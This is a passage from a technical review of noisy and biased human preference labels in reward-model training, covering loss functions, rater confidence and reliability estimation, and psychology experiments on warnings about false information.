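This is weaker evidence against RIME than it sounds. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time. RIME came first in 37% of cases on Walker and 44% on Quadruped, and did clearly worse than 25% only on HalfCheetah. At least one of the simpler methods beat it in most cases, but a developer would have had to know which one to choose. RUNE tended to be the most stable, while SURF often did worst, possibly because it uses its own reward model to label extra comparisons, which multiplies any errors.

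Some systematic errors do less harm than random ones. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model judge images of CartPole, a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart. The judge was wrong 45.8% of the time, mostly on images that looked alike. A controller trained on its labels scored −201, where 0 would be perfect, while one trained with the same share of random errors scored −2,237. Confusing two nearly identical positions gives the reward model little false information. With a larger judge that erred 7% of the time, systematic errors did more harm, scoring −158 against −22 for random errors, though that comparison rests on a single run.

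### Modeling the bias itself

When most raters share a bias, the reward model needs information about that bias. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes building this information into the Bradley-Terry model. The adjustment depends on how well a rater's choices are expected to match their true preferences, given limits such as gaps in knowledge and cognitive biases. In tests where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to features such as factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

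A simple version shows what such a model could do in the example with 1,000 comparisons. Suppose a share b of raters always picks the longer response and the rest follow the Bradley-Terry model. Then

P(label favors the longer response) = b + (1 − b) σ(r_longer − r_shorter)

With b = 0.7, biased raters account for all 350 labels that favor the longer response when the shorter one is better. The other 150 labels in those comparisons favor the shorter response, so the model scores it higher. In the remaining 500 comparisons, even the unbiased raters must have chosen the longer response, so the model scores that one higher. It gets every comparison right using the same labels that led to errors when it was given only ε.

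The estimate of b doesn't have to be exact, since any value above 0.4 gives the right ranking here. But the labels alone can't distinguish a bias towards long responses from a real preference for them. If the preference is real, assuming b = 0.7 would teach the model to favor responses that most people like less. The developer needs other evidence to tell which it is, such as expert judgments on comparisons where the shorter response seems better.

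## Asking raters how sure they are

It is hard to tell from the labels alone which of them are flipped, and impossible to detect a bias that most raters share. Developers can easily collect more information through the rating form. After comparing two responses, a rater can also mark how much better the chosen one is and how sure she is, and the developer can record who she is. If any of these details is related to how often the labels are wrong, the developer could use it to tell the reward model which labels are more likely to be wrong, instead of only warning it that some are.

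### Strength, confidence and accuracy

A rater's confidence is different from the strength of her preference. If two responses are identical except that one has a typo, she can be certain that the other is slightly better. If they recommend different doses of a drug, she may know that one must be much better without knowing which. Confidence is also different from accuracy, since she can be certain and wrong.

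Rating forms often mix up how much better a response is with how sure the rater is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons and offered raters four grades: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". The last grade covers both raters who saw almost no difference and raters who couldn't tell. Training should treat these cases differently, because a near-tie is evidence that the two scores should be close, while a guess is hardly evidence of anything and should barely change the scores learned from other labels.

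### What a loss does with "slightly better"

Suppose a rater marks A as slightly better than B, and the developer decides to trust that label at 65%. One way to put this into the loss is a soft label:

loss = −0.65 ln σ(d) − 0.35 ln σ(−d)

Label smoothing has the same form but uses one value for every label, whereas here the value depends on the grade. One set of values in *Beyond Binary Preferences* runs from 0.95 for the strongest of four grades to 0.65 for the weakest. For the weakest grade, the push towards the label is 0.65 − σ(d), where d is the margin. This is zero at d = ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62. The soft label therefore sets a target margin of 0.62, and training raises margins below it and lowers margins above it.

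The developer could instead keep the plain label and multiply its loss by 0.3:

loss = −0.3 ln σ(d)

The push is now 0.3 σ(−d), which is always positive. If no other label opposes this one, the margin keeps growing, but more slowly than at full weight. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced a loss of this kind in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, with weights of 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better".

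The mixture loss offers another route, with an error rate of 0.35 for this label alone. Llama 2's reward models used yet another, a required margin m that grows with the stated strength:

loss = −ln σ(d − m)

In one version, m is 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the strongest grade to the weakest, so "slightly better" has m = 1. The table shows the push each loss gives this label.

| Margin d | Standard | Soft label 0.65 | Weight 0.3 | Mixture, ε = 0.35 | Required margin 1 |
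|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.603 | 0.286 | 0.037 | 0.982 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.381 | 0.219 | 0.137 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.731 |
| 0.62 | 0.350 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.125 | 0.594 |
| 3 | 0.047 | −0.303 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.119 |

The soft label, the weight and the mixture all start with the same push of 0.15 and then diverge. If the model has learned from other data that A is better by 3, the soft label pulls that margin down hard, while the weight and the mixture barely move it. The soft label therefore suits a rater who saw a near-tie, and the other two suit a rater who was unsure. The required margin gives weak labels at least as much push as the standard loss does, and strong labels even more, so it doesn't discount weak labels.

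With many labels, the losses also converge to different reward gaps. Suppose 73% of raters pick A, 27% pick B, and everyone marks "slightly better". The Bradley-Terry gap is then 1, and the weighted loss gives the same gap because the weight scales down every label's gradient equally. The soft label gives a gap of only 0.28, because it discounts each label for disagreement that the opposing labels already show. The required margin gives 1.65.

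*Beyond Binary Preferences* avoids choosing these numbers by hand. It uses an ordinal model, in which the chance of each grade depends on the margin and on a few thresholds that training learns along with the scores. With thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃,

P(at least "slightly better") = σ(d − ζ₁)

P(at least "better") = σ(d − ζ₂)

P("much better") = σ(d − ζ₃)

The chance of exactly "slightly better" is the first probability minus the second. If ζ₁ = 0.5 and ζ₂ = 1.5, a "slightly better" label pulls the margin towards 1, halfway between them. A "much better" label has no upper threshold, so its loss is −ln σ(d − ζ₃), the same as Llama 2's loss with m = ζ₃. Llama 2's required margin therefore suits the top grade but omits the upper limit that a weaker grade implies.

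The paper also proves that the scores and thresholds can grow together without limit if the model places every training label in the right interval. It adds a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this.

Preference strengths can also come from models instead of raters. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) computes soft labels and margins from the scores of ten reward models, so its method is another way of treating labels as doubtful when models contradict them.

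### Whether sure raters make fewer mistakes

Raters are more consistent when their preference is strong. The repeat labels in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied error rates of 15% for "much better" choices and 29% for "slightly better" ones, so the paper tested its models only on the "much better" choices.

*PADMÉ* (2026), which creates comparisons for testing automatic judges of AI agents, had three people mark each of their choices as a guess, a leaning or certain. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three people were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. If the raters picked each side about equally often, alpha is roughly 2A − 1, where A is the rate at which two raters agree. The formula for independent errors then gives error rates of 13% on the pairs where all three were certain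 and 24% on the others.

The strength of raters' preferences adds less information once several raters agree. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a dataset with several raters per comparison. It hid one rater's judgment and kept only comparisons on which all the others chose the same response. The hidden rater agreed with the others 3.65 percentage points more often when their preferences were strong than when they were weak. According to the paper, these data can't show whether strong preferences reflect larger gaps in quality or less noise.

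Raters who agree can share the same mistake, so checking their confidence against an outside standard is a harder test. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) recorded people's confidence from 1 to 5 and whether each rating was correct. Experts' average confidence was 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. Junior raters averaged 3.58 and 3.40. With 2,530 ratings, that difference was unlikely to be chance, but the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.095. Experts who knew the subject better were no more accurate.

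The averages imply that only about a third of the ratings were correct, so the task was hard, and confidence may be more informative on easier tasks. But developers most need to know which labels to doubt when the comparisons are hard.

Confidence can also depend on which response a rater chose. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a small study, asked people which of two image generators had produced the more negative pictures. Their average confidence was 4.3 out of 5 when they named DALL·E 3 and 3.7 when they named SDXL. Confidence also didn't consistently follow agreement among raters. A developer who weighted these labels by confidence would give more influence to the ones that named DALL·E 3.

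A label with a 15% error rate is worth 1.73 in log-odds and one with a 29% error rate is worth 0.90, which suggests that a strong label should count about twice as much as a weaker one. The estimates from *PADMÉ* give a ratio of 1.6. The weights in *HelpSteer2-Preference* run from 1 to 3, which is steeper than either ratio.

Giving confident labels much more weight is risky when the confident raters are wrong. Suppose six raters correctly mark A "slightly better", while three who were misled by B's authoritative tone mark B "much better". The standard loss puts A ahead by ln(6/3) = 0.69. If "slightly better" labels get a weight of 1 and "much better" labels a weight of 3, the labels for B outweigh those for A by nine to six, and B ends up ahead by ln(9/6) = 0.41.

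### Training on strength ratings

*HelpSteer2-Preference* is the cleanest test of whether strength ratings are worth using, because Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained on the same comparisons with and without them. Three to five people judged each comparison and could not call it a tie. After filtering, 6,766 comparisons remained for training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The table gives its accuracy on RewardBench when training started from the ordinary language model and from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings.

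| Loss | From the language model | From the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, strength ignored | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Required margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Weighting by strength added about one point both times. The size of the gain is uncertain because Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, evaluated several checkpoints from each run, and reported the best RewardBench score. When they adapted the three losses to DPO, the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were practically equal, at 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points.

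*Beyond Binary Preferences* compared the ordinal model with the three hand-tuned losses on three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each trained separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The next table shows each method's average over the six results. RM-Bench is a second test of choosing the better response.

| Method | RewardBench | RewardBench, lowest to highest | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
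| Soft labels | 73.8 | 69.4–80.7 | 59.9 |
| Required margin | 75.4 | 70.7–80.2 | 62.8 |
| Weighted by strength | 76.8 | 73.0–80.0 | 62.0 |
| Ordinal, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 74.9–84.3 | 63.8 |

The ordinal model had the best average on both tests, but it came first on RewardBench in only three of the six settings. The main comparison also leaves out the standard loss, so it shows how to use strength ratings but not whether they are worth collecting.

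A separate analysis did include the standard loss, for one base model. The ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the model trained with the standard loss. When the ordinal model was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for the standard model. The lower error count is good evidence for the ordinal model. The smaller lead is weaker evidence, because the penalty on thresholds also keeps all the scores small, which shrinks the gaps between them.

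The paper also trained its best model on corrupted labels. Besides the random labels described earlier, it tried shift noise, which moved each affected label one grade up or down.

| Labels affected | RewardBench, random noise | RewardBench, shift noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 80.4 | 82.8 |
| 50% | 75.7 | 82.9 |
| 75% | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| 100% | 53.2 | 84.6 |

The paper's claim that performance with 25% random labels matches the clean result holds on RM-Bench, where the score went from 65.4 to 65.5, but not on RewardBench, where it fell by almost four points. Only about 11% of all labels would have favored the wrong response at this noise level, since a random grade often favors the correct one.

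Shift noise can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it never reverses a preference. The model did as well when every grade was off by one as when every grade was right, so the fine distinctions between grades seem to contribute little to ranking. The shift results vary by almost four points without a pattern, and each comes from a single run. Many of the differences between methods in the main comparison are no larger than this variation. The paper didn't test the other losses with noise, so the results don't show that ordinal labels make a model more robust.

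### Dropping doubtful comparisons

The simplest way to use strength and confidence is to discard weak labels. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each comparison and dropped the 10% of comparisons where these were more than two grades apart. For each remaining comparison, they averaged the three judgments and rounded the result, then dropped the comparison if it came to zero, which removed 22% of the samples. This excludes, for example, a comparison where two raters slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other.

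Agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. But removing dissenting votes will raise agreement even if the dissenters were right. If four raters give grades of −2, 1, 1 and 2, the procedure drops the −2 and the comparison looks unanimous.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested filtering with the best possible confidence estimates. They trained a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model wrote pairs of summaries or chat responses, and the researchers labeled these pairs with three kinds of error: random flips, Bradley-Terry noise, and noise in the scores. They defined each pair's confidence as the sigmoid of the gap between its two true scores, dropped pairs below a threshold, and trained with DPO on the rest.

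A threshold of 0.8 removes every pair with a gap below 1.39. Although this discarded more than half of the data, it improved the results at every error rate for Bradley-Terry noise and noisy scores, because those errors occur mostly in close comparisons. It didn't help with random flips, which are equally common at every gap, so filtering left their error rate unchanged. A threshold of 0.99 made the results worse for all three kinds of error because too little data remained.

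Gao and colleagues derived confidence from the true scores, so a developer who relies on raters' own impressions should expect a smaller benefit. Filtering also removes the close comparisons, which a reward model needs to learn the scale of the scores, and the win rates in their study may not reflect this loss.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

Instead of asking raters how sure they are, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method by Chen, Bennett and colleagues, gives every rater k a reliability η between 0 and 1:

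P(rater k prefers A) = η_k σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_k) σ(r_B − r_A)

This is the mixture model with a separate error rate, 1 − η, for each rater. Training estimates the scores and the reliabilities together.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, propose a more detailed version called RGPO, for datasets in which several people judge each comparison. It estimates how often each rater answers A, B or "tie" when the truth is A, B or a tie, so it can detect raters who avoid taking sides. The method infers the true answer to each comparison from the votes, giving more reliable raters more weight, then uses those answers to update its estimates for each rater, and repeats both steps. Finally, it drops the comparisons it classifies as ties and trains with DPO on the rest, giving more weight to those on which reliable raters agree.

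The weights vary less than one might expect. With the settings Huang and colleagues chose, an even split gets a weight of 0.50, a three-to-two vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.51, and a unanimous vote gets 0.88.

The next table shows what each part contributed for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons and 227 raters. MultiPref also records raters' confidence, so Huang and colleagues could test the effect of including it. The figures are win rates against fixed GPT-4 baselines, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for length.

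| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All raters' votes count equally | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Same, without the least confident comparisons | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Same, with weights for agreement | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Answers inferred from raters' reliability | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Estimated reliability helped more than raters' own confidence. Most of the gain came from the inferred answers, and weighting by agreement did little on its own. But RGPO also classified 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal votes, so part of its advantage may come from dropping more disputed comparisons.

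The results on HelpSteer2 suggest the same thing. That dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each judgment's position in the list in place of the rater's identity, as if the same person had always come first. RGPO still improved the length-corrected win rate in all six tests on the dataset. Typical scores differed by position, so position may carry some information about who was rating. If it doesn't, the improvement must have come from something other than knowing the raters.

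The method measures reliability by agreement with the consensus, which fails when most raters share a bias. Suppose again that 70% of raters always choose the longer response, 30% always choose the better one, and the longer response is better half the time. If several people judge each comparison, the method can end up treating the longer response as the correct answer every time. It then rates the biased raters as perfectly reliable and the careful raters as correct on only half of the comparisons. The careful raters' labels get a weight of ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, so the method ignores the only people who always chose the better response.

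A developer can avoid this by mixing comparisons with carefully checked answers into each rater's work and measuring reliability on those. The developer needs many of these comparisons. Over 20 of them, a rater who errs 10% of the time makes two mistakes on average and one who errs 30% of the time makes six, but chance can easily hide the difference.

### What knowing each label's reliability adds

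Reliability estimates help only if some labels are much more reliable than others. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives a reason to doubt that raters differ so much, because inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms is common among typical raters and not limited to a few bad ones. The median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar prompts they had rated, and the median PluriHarms rater did so on about a third.

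When labels on close comparisons are flipped at random, the information each label carries is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. This rule lets us calculate how much it helps to know which raters err more. Suppose half the labels come from a more accurate group of raters and half from a less accurate group, with an average error rate of 20%. The table shows how many extra labels a developer who knew only the average would need to match one who knew both groups' rates.

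| Error rates of the two groups | Extra labels needed |
|---|---|
| 15% and 25% | 3% |
| 10% and 30% | 11% |
| 5% and 35% | 25% |
| 0% and 40% | 44% |

Unless the groups differ greatly, buying a few more labels may be easier than finding out who is reliable.

The answer changes if the errors can take any form, including a shared bias. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study data in which each observation has its own known chance of being corrupt, and the corrupt values can be as misleading as possible. For the average of bounded data, they prove that the best achievable squared error is, up to constant factors, the smallest value of

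1 / N(t) + t²

where N(t) is the number of observations whose chance of corruption is at most t. A simple method achieves this: choose the best t, average the observations up to that threshold, and discard the rest.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 observations each have a 1% chance of being corrupt, and the other 9,000 each have a 25% chance. Using only the better group gives a squared error of 1/1,000 + 0.01² = 0.0011. Using all the observations and knowing only the average corruption rate, 22.6%, gives 1/10,000 + 0.226² = 0.051. Knowing which observations to trust therefore makes the squared error about 46 times smaller, a difference that no number of extra observations of the same mixed quality could make up.

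Chaudhuri and colleagues prove similar results for linear regression, but the gap between their upper and lower limits grows with the number of features. They don't study preference labels, but developers can still learn from the contrast with random flips. If the errors in the worse group were random, its 9,000 labels would carry as much information as 2,250 clean ones, and discarding them would lose about 70% of the information in the dataset. Discarding them could still be the safest choice if the errors might be systematic.

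Chaudhuri and colleagues' method doesn't need exact rates, only estimates that are too low by at most a constant factor. They suggest that past performance can often provide such estimates. Basing them on stated confidence is riskier. If the 1,000 trusted observations were corrupt 20% of the time instead of 1%, the error would be about 1/1,000 + 0.2² = 0.041, hardly better than the 0.051 from knowing only the average rate.

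## What people do when told that some feedback is false

Psychologists have told gamblers, readers of headlines and eyewitnesses that some of their information is wrong, then observed what they learn from it. These people are in the position of the reward model rather than the rater, because they have to learn from a mix of true and false reports. The results that matter in each experiment are whether the warning made people rely less on false information and whether it also made them rely less on true information.

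### Sources with a stated error rate

*Disinformation elicits learning biases* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2026) reports the closest human parallel to training with a known error rate. Participants chose repeatedly between two slot machines and had to work out which one paid out 75% of the time and which paid out 25%. They learned whether a machine had paid only from a computerized agent, and some agents occasionally lied, reporting a win as a loss or a loss as a win.

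In the main study, one agent told the truth 100% of the time, one 75% and one 50%. Participants learned these rates beforehand and had to pass a quiz on the instructions. A star rating identified the agent on every trial, but nothing marked the individual lies. The bonus depended on what the machines actually paid, so believing a false report earned nothing. The analysis covered 204 people, who each played eight rounds. Each round had three new pairs of machines, with 15 choices per pair and five reports from each agent.

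Bayes' rule gives the ideal response. Suppose a learner considers every payout rate equally likely at first, so that the expected rate is 50%. After one reported win from an agent with truth rate c, the expected rate becomes

(1 + c) / 3

After one reported win, the estimated chance that the machine pays should rise from 50% to 67% if the agent is fully reliable, and half as far, to 58%, if the agent is 75% reliable. A report from a 50% reliable agent shouldn't change the estimate, because that agent is equally likely to report a win whether or not the machine paid.

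Participants gave more weight to feedback from more reliable agents. Compared with a reported loss, a reported win multiplied the odds of choosing the same machine again by about 4.1 when it came from the reliable agent, 1.6 from the 75% agent and 1.3 from the 50% agent. The 50% agent's reports carried no information, so the last figure should have been 1. People still repeated a choice about 5 percentage points more often after that agent reported a win than after it reported a loss, and learning from its reports made their choices less accurate.

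An earlier study by the same team found no such overall effect of the 50% agent. It had 104 participants, who dealt with one pair of machines at a time instead of three, and its agents told the truth 50%, 70%, 85% or 100% of the time. Vidal-Perez and colleagues suggest that the heavier load in the main study made worthless reports harder to ignore. They also point out that participants knew the 50% agent lied half the time, but that nobody had told them this made its reports equivalent to random ones.

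### How people departed from the ideal

Vidal-Perez and colleagues compared two kinds of model of the participants' choices. In the first, a Bayesian learner updates its beliefs using the agents' truth rates. In the second, called the credit model, each report raises or lowers the machine's value by a fixed amount, set separately for each agent. The credit model fitted 71% of participants better than a Bayesian model that used the stated truth rates. But it fitted only 54% of participants better than a Bayesian model that could use wrong truth rates for the two lying agents, a result that could easily be chance. Much of the behavior therefore resembles Bayesian reasoning with the wrong truth rates. In the Bayesian model that allowed wrong rates, the estimated truth rate of the 50% agent was typically about 8 points too high.

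Wrong rates don't fully explain the results, though. The researchers simulated Bayesian players and fitted the credit model to their choices to find out how much credit an ideal learner would give. Real participants gave the fully reliable agent more credit than the simulated players did, by a median of 0.74 over players who used the stated rates and 0.62 over players who could use wrong ones. The average credit for this agent was about 1.5, so roughly half of it was overreaction.

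The overreaction to reliable reports was stronger just after an unreliable one. A reliable report had about twice the effect on the odds of repeating a choice when the previous report on the same pair of machines had come from the 50% agent instead of the reliable one. Some increase makes sense, since a learner who has just received a worthless report still has more to learn. But none of the simulated models reproduced the effect. It also disappeared when the previous report was about a different pair, so unreliable reports didn't make people overreact to everything that followed.

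Participants also learned more from good news than from bad. The table shows the average credit for each kind of report. The relative bias is the difference between the two credits divided by their combined size, calculated for each participant and then averaged.

| Agent's truth rate | Credit for a reported win | Credit for a reported loss | Difference | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.61 | −0.03 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
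| 75% | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 1.83 | 1.25 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

With the two lying agents, people learned from wins and practically ignored losses. They had some reason to trust wins more, but not nearly enough to justify this. Participants chose the better machine 62% of the time, so the machines they chose paid out on about 56% of trials. At that rate, 79% of the wins and 70% of the losses reported by the agent that told the truth 75% of the time would be true. The simulated Bayesian players learned more from losses than from wins.

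The evidence that unreliable sources strengthen this bias is much weaker than the evidence that people overreact to the reliable agent. In the main study, the difference in credit between good and bad news was about the same for all three agents. Only the relative bias was larger for the liars, which is what dividing a constant difference by a smaller total produces. The bias did grow in absolute terms in the earlier study. However, a habit of repeating choices can also look like a preference for good news, and simulations of such a habit produced a smaller version of the same pattern.

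### Guessing which reports are lies

A person who knows an agent's error rate and something about the machine can partly work out which reports are false. Suppose a machine is known to pay 75% of the time. If the agent that is right 75% of the time reports a win, the report has a 90% chance of being true, but if it reports a loss, the chance is only 50%. The mixture loss makes the same calculation when it combines the error rate with the model's margin.

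Vidal-Perez and colleagues calculated the probability that a Bayesian player would have given each report of being true. On average, that player would have rated the 50% agent's true reports 10 percentage points more likely to be true than its lies. For the 75% agent, the difference was 8 points. A player who knows an agent's error rate and makes 15 choices per pair can therefore make only a weak guess about whether an individual report is true.

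People seem to have acted on such guesses. According to another version of the credit model, a report certain to be true would have received 0.21 more credit than one certain to be false, a larger difference than any other model predicted. This estimate is rough because it relies on the machines' real payout rates, which the participants didn't know.

This extra credit may not help the learner. A report looks true when it agrees with what the learner already believes, so a person who starts out wrong will give extra credit to reports that confirm the mistake. The problem is clearest with the 50% agent. A well-informed player can recognize many of its lies, but only from what they learned from the other agents, so even the reports that seem true add nothing new.

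### What the stated rates contributed

The star ratings were more informative than a general warning that some reports were false. Participants could use them to judge how much weight to give each agent, though not which reports were lies. The three agents reported equally often, and their reports were wrong 0%, 25% and 50% of the time. On close questions, the information in a report with error rate ε is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², as it is for preference labels. Someone who knew only the average rate of 25% would therefore need about 67% more reports to learn as much as someone who knew each agent's rate.

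Knowing how often a single agent's reports are true matters less in this game. A person who believed every report from the 75% agent would eventually conclude that the machines pay 62.5% and 37.5% of the time instead of 75% and 25%. The gap would be half its true size, but the better machine would still look better. Random label errors likewise shrink the gaps between scores in a simple reward model without changing their order.

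The experiment can't show how much the ratings helped, because every participant received them. Measuring that would require a second group who met the same agents without knowing how often each one lied. The experiment also leaves open whether people react to dishonesty or to error. An agent that lies on a quarter of trials is statistically the same as one that guesses at random on half of them, but participants might respond to the two differently. The editors of eLife, which published *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, address this in their assessment, calling the main findings compelling but asking for further work to confirm the role of disinformation.

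The participants also didn't have to discover how reliable each source was. In a follow-up, *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) studied sources that leaned towards good reports, towards bad reports or neither way. People told the three kinds apart and corrected for the bias, but not enough. After meeting biased sources, they also mistook unbiased sources for biased ones. They prioritised learning about the sources over learning which options were valuable, and their performance suffered.

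In a PhD thesis with three studies of learning from false information, Razi found that people kept learning from information even when it was explicitly marked as false, and that this learning was biased.

### Less trust or better discrimination

Unlike the star ratings, a general warning applies to everything a person reads or hears. It can make people more suspicious without making them any better at telling true from false. Discrimination here means trust in true items minus trust in false ones, so a warning improves it only if it lowers trust in false items more than in true ones.

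The next table gives an invented example. A general warning reduces belief in every kind of item by 15 points. The located warning marks half of the false items, and people reject all of those and treat the rest as before. The last two columns show how often people are right when they believe or reject an item.

| | True items believed | False items believed | Discrimination | Right if 20% of items are false | Right if 80% are false |
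|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 76% | 64% |
| General warning | 65% | 25% | 40 points | 67% | 73% |
| Located warning | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 80% | 80% |

The general warning cut belief in false items from 40% to 25%, but it did not change people's ability to tell true items from false ones. A researcher who tested only false items would miss this and call the warning a success. In this example, the warning makes people more accurate when most items are false and less accurate when most are true. Most preference labels are correct, so extra suspicion alone would do more harm than good in training a reward model.

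### Warnings about false headlines

A large experiment on political news found almost exactly this pattern. For *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2021), Clayton, Blair and colleagues recruited 2,994 Americans online in May 2017. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else rated the accuracy of three true and six false headlines from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"). Some first read a general warning about misleading articles, modeled on one Facebook had used. Others saw a "Disputed" or "Rated false" tag, which named two fact-checking organizations, under four of the six false headlines. Some got both the warning and the tags.

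The table shows how each measure changed the ratings when used alone. For the two kinds of tag, the false-headline figures cover only tagged headlines.

| Measure | False headlines | True headlines | Change in discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| "Disputed" tags | −0.24 | +0.06 | +0.30 |
| "Rated false" tags | −0.34 | +0.03 | +0.37 |

The general warning slightly reduced trust in false headlines, and reduced trust in true ones by at least as much. The difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant, so there is no evidence that people got better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The tags lowered trust only in the headlines that carried them, and their small effects on true headlines could be due to chance. Including the two untagged false headlines lowers the average reduction for false headlines to 0.15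 with "Disputed" tags and 0.21 with "Rated false" tags. Both are still at least about twice the effect of the general warning.

The warning did poorly even though it told people how to spot false articles as well as that some were false. But all participants had rated other political statements for accuracy earlier in the survey, which may have made the unwarned group more suspicious too and reduced the warning's effect. The warning also didn't say how common false headlines were. They made up two-thirds of the headlines in this experiment, so a reader who became much more suspicious of everything would have made fewer mistakes.

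Adding the general warning to the tags didn't make the tags work better, but the tags may have limited the warning's harm. Among people who saw "Rated false" tags, the warning changed the ratings of true headlines by about +0.02 instead of −0.12. Perhaps people who can see where some of the errors are have less reason to doubt everything else. But this difference is one result among many in the study, so it could also be luck.

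Marking some items as false can change how people see the unmarked ones. Pennycook and Rand (2017), cited by Clayton and colleagues, found an "implied truth effect": tagging some false stories made untagged false stories seem slightly more accurate, by about 0.03 points on a similar scale. Clayton and colleagues measured increases of 0.02 and 0.04, but their study was too small to distinguish these from zero.

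Trusting unmarked items more can be reasonable. Six of the nine headlines were false (67%), but after four of those were tagged, only two of the five untagged headlines were false (40%). Still, a missing tag doesn't prove that a headline is true. Similarly, preference labels that a detection method hasn't flagged deserve a little more trust than before, but not full trust.

Explaining how people go wrong may help more than telling them to be careful. Clayton and colleagues describe an experiment by Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) on false information that keeps influencing people after a correction. A warning that explained how corrected information can keep affecting a reader's beliefs worked better than a warning that the media sometimes don't check facts before publishing, although neither removed the effect entirely. Ecker and colleagues called the explanatory warning specific, but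 it described how the error happens and didn't identify which statement was false.

### Warnings to eyewitnesses

Warnings have worked much better in memory experiments. In a typical experiment, people watch a film or slides of an accident or a crime, and later read an account of it that contains false details, such as a stop sign where there had been a yield sign. Many then remember the false detail, or fail to remember the true one. In some versions, the experimenter warns people about the account just before testing their memory.

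*How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined the results of 25 papers on warning people about false details in an account of an event they had witnessed. Without a warning, people answered 51.5% of questions correctly when the account had given a false detail, and 74.7% of comparable questions when it had not. A warning raised accuracy on the first kind of question by 11.8 points, to 63.3%, and lowered it on the second kind by 3.3 points, to 71.4%, though the decrease was not statistically significant.

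Blank and Launay report that warnings reduced the misinformation effect to 43% of its original size, a figure they get by dividing an odds ratio of 1.47 by one of 3.40. But an odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so the division makes the remaining effect look larger than it is. The harm done by a false detail fell from 23.2 percentage points to 8.1, or to about 35% of its original size.

Warnings also made people less likely to report the false details. Such answers fell from 42.3% to 28.5% among people who had read the false details, and rose slightly, from 17.7% to 19.5%, among those who had not.

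One likely reason a warning helped witnesses more than readers of headlines is that the witnesses also had their own memory of the event. They were told to doubt the written account, not the film, and to rely on what they had seen, so they knew which source was the problem. Readers of an unfamiliar headline had little to judge it by except how plausible it sounded.

The small loss of accuracy on other questions doesn't show whether warned witnesses also doubted true statements. In some experiments, these questions were about details the account had repeated correctly, but in others they were about details it had left out or mentioned only vaguely, and those answers show little about trust in what the account got right. Clayton and colleagues cite two studies, from 2007 and 2010, in which warned witnesses overcorrected and recognized fewer true items than unwarned ones. Psychologists call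 this the tainted truth effect, and Clayton and colleagues suggest it may explain their own result with true headlines.

### Whether more specific warnings work better

The warnings in the eyewitness studies differed in how much they revealed. Blank and Launay sort them into four levels:

- The account may contain errors, for example because an inexperienced police cadet wrote it.
- The account does contain errors.
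- No correct answer to any test question appears in the account.
- One named detail is false, for example that the woman in the film had cereal for breakfast.

The first two are general warnings without an error rate. The third amounts to an error rate of 100% on everything the test covers, so a witness can safely rule out any answer they remember reading in the account. The fourth identifies exactly where the error is.

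Blank and Launay found no significant difference between the levels, though one would expect each to work better than the one before. Some levels had very few results, and one or two unusual studies strongly affected the averages, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* cites their analysis as showing that warnings that identify the false details work better than others, but Blank and Launay's statistical test doesn't support that.

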